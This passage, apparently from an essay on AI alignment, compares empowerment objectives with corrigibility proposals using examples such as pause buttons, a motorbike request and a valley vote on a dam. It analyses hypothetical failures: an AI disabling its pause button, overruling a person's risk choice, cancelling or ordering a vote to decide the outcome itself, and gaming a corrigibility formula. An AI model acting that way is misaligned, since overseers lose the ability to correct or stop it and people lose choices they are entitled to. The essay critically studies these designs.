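Help that adds ten bits multiplies a person's options by about a thousand. Under the objective as defined, an AI that helpful would disable the pause button for somebody who wanted to use it one day in 500. It would leave the destroy button on only if it expected her to press it very rarely. For example, if its help adds 3 bits, she pauses it in one period out of twenty, and the discount factor is 0.99, the limit is about one expected press in 2,000 periods.

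Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such an AI may refuse to let people destroy or even pause it when refusing raises their total power. But the AI itself estimates that total. People want a pause button mainly in case the AI is mistaken, and an AI that overestimates its own usefulness has the strongest reason to disable the button.

### Respect or paternalism?

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to withhold things that people might use to hurt themselves, though they haven't analysed this formally. Suppose the woman asks for a motorbike. It would double the number of things she can reach, which adds 1 bit, but there is some risk of an accident that would leave her with no power at all. With the same settings, and counting only her power afterwards, the AI would provide the motorbike if the risk were below these limits:

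| Her power now | Largest risk the AI accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit (two sure options) | 1 in 3 |
| 3 bits (eight sure options) | 1 in 15 |
| 10 bits (about 1,000 sure options) | 1 in 2,047 |

The more a person can already do, the less risk the AI lets her take, because she has more to lose. Most people would probably expect a rich and capable adult to have more say over her own risks than the AI allows. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others, and few would call that paternalistic.

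When the AI asks her to confirm an order and then carries it out, it checks that she means what she says, which seems respectful, if slightly annoying. Refusing her the motorbike overrules a choice she understands and has made clearly. A defender of the refusal can answer that the AI only declines to hand the motorbike over, as a friend might decline to lend her his. That is a good answer if she can buy one in town. But if the AI controls nearly everything she could get, as in the scenario Christiano and Soares discussed, declining to supply something is very close to forbidding it.

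The AI refuses because it ranks the choices she could make later above the one she is making now. Unlike ordinary paternalists, it doesn't think it knows what is good for her. It has no view about motorbikes and wouldn't interfere merely because a plan seemed foolish or in bad taste. But she may reasonably rank her present choice above the later ones.

### Accepting correction as the only aim

Another design tries to avoid these conflicts by giving the AI no goal that a person's orders could obstruct. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training an AI whose only aim is to empower its *principal*, the person who directs it, to understand, correct and stop it. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts correction without resisting. This proposal and the empowerment objective, which Potham also worked on with Heitzig, lead to opposite answers about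 the buttons. A corrigible AI would preserve itself only because its principal may need it, and would stop doing so as soon as she told it to shut down.

Their examples show how far the AI must defer to its principal. If it finds a refrigerator door open, it closes it, because spoilage can't be reversed, and then tells her in case she had left it open on purpose. If she tells it to throw away everything in the pantry, it is not allowed to take the good cans to a food bank instead. If she asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and it refuses and offers accurate history, it fails their test, because it is pursuing something other than her control over it.

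Such an AI wouldn't disable its pause button or overrule the woman about the motorbike, but it also wouldn't protect the young couple unless she cared about them. Potham and Harms would deal with this outside the AI's aim, by certifying and auditing principals, making them legally liable, and adding technical limits on certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. These limits fit awkwardly with having a single aim. Potham and Harms leave AI systems with several principals, including democratic control, to future research. Their design keeps the AI's own judgement out of conflicts between people, so the outcome depends on who gets to be principal.

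There is little evidence about whether this design would work. Introducing an interview recorded in October 2025, Wiblin reports Harms's view that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. The aim is also hard to state mathematically. One formula scored an AI by how much better people did when their orders came from their own values than from random values. Its proposer later found that an AI could satisfy the formula by obeying only in hypothetical cases while wrecking the real world. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Harms and Gillen disagree about whether an early attempt at this design would make a superintelligence behave any better. Harms thinks it is the most plausible path, and Gillen is sceptical.

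Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a method that keeps the AI's other goals but removes its reason to resist correction. An AI may resist a correction because it expects to get less reward afterwards. In Hudson's method, the AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent corrections without losing any reward, and then chooses one action at a time by that prediction. Blocking a correction gains it nothing, because the prediction is already made as if no correction will happen. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, through prompts, in language models. In principle, designers could apply the method to an empowerment objective. The AI would still try to make the woman more capable and might still refuse her the motorbike, but it would have no reason to touch the buttons.

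### Choices that people can only make together

No one person can decide whether a valley's residents should dam their river, or how long humanity should reflect before it settles other stars. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* treats individuals' loss of agency and humanity's loss of its ability to steer as different kinds of disempowerment. An AI could protect individual agency by giving each person more options, and still take away humanity's ability to steer by making every collective decision itself.

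Suppose that 1,001 people vote on the dam. When Heitzig and Potham calculate one woman's power, they average everybody else's behaviour over all the goals they might have. If those goals favour the two sides equally, the other 1,000 votes are like coin tosses, and they split evenly only about 2.5% of the time. Her vote therefore raises the chance of the result she wants from 50% to 51.3%. At Heitzig and Potham's recommended setting, her power over the question is:

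| How the valley decides | Dam, if she wants it | No dam, if she wants that | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a vote | 51.3% | 51.3% | −0.93 bits |
| The AI announces that there will be a dam | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

By this measure, each of the 1,001 voters gains almost one bit if the AI cancels the vote and decides for them, because a certain outcome scores higher than a gamble under this setting. If outcomes were weighted in proportion to their probability, holding the vote would score higher than cancelling it, but only by 0.04 bits, and the AI could make up for that with a small gift to each voter.

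As a group, the voters can bring about either result, which gives them 1 bit of power. If the AI decides, they have none. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that designers could measure the power of groups as well as individuals, which would capture this loss. But ten farmers can form 1,023 groups, and 300 people can form about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the designers would have to decide which groups matter. Presumably they would include the ten owners who need a flood bank, but not three brothers who want to drive a neighbour off his land.

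A group also needs a procedure for deciding, and the procedure can determine the result even if nobody changes her mind. Suppose the choice is between a large dam, a small dam and no dam, and the voters fall into three equal camps:

| Camp | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers on the hill | Large dam | Small dam | No dam |
| Farmers by the river | Small dam | No dam | Large dam |
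| Anglers | No dam | Large dam | Small dam |

Suppose a valley is split into three equal camps over a proposed dam. Two camps prefer a large dam to a small one, two prefer a small dam to none, and two prefer no dam to a large one. If the valley votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left until last always wins. An AI that only set the order of the votes would therefore decide the result, without having to persuade anyone.

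If people in a valley disagree about a dam, the AI could let them choose their own procedure for settling the matter, but it would have to decide who gets to take part in that choice. The tenants may leave next spring, the town downstream would flood if the dam failed, and the children will live with the dam longest. The AI could ask all of them who should have a vote, but then it would need a rule for counting their answers.
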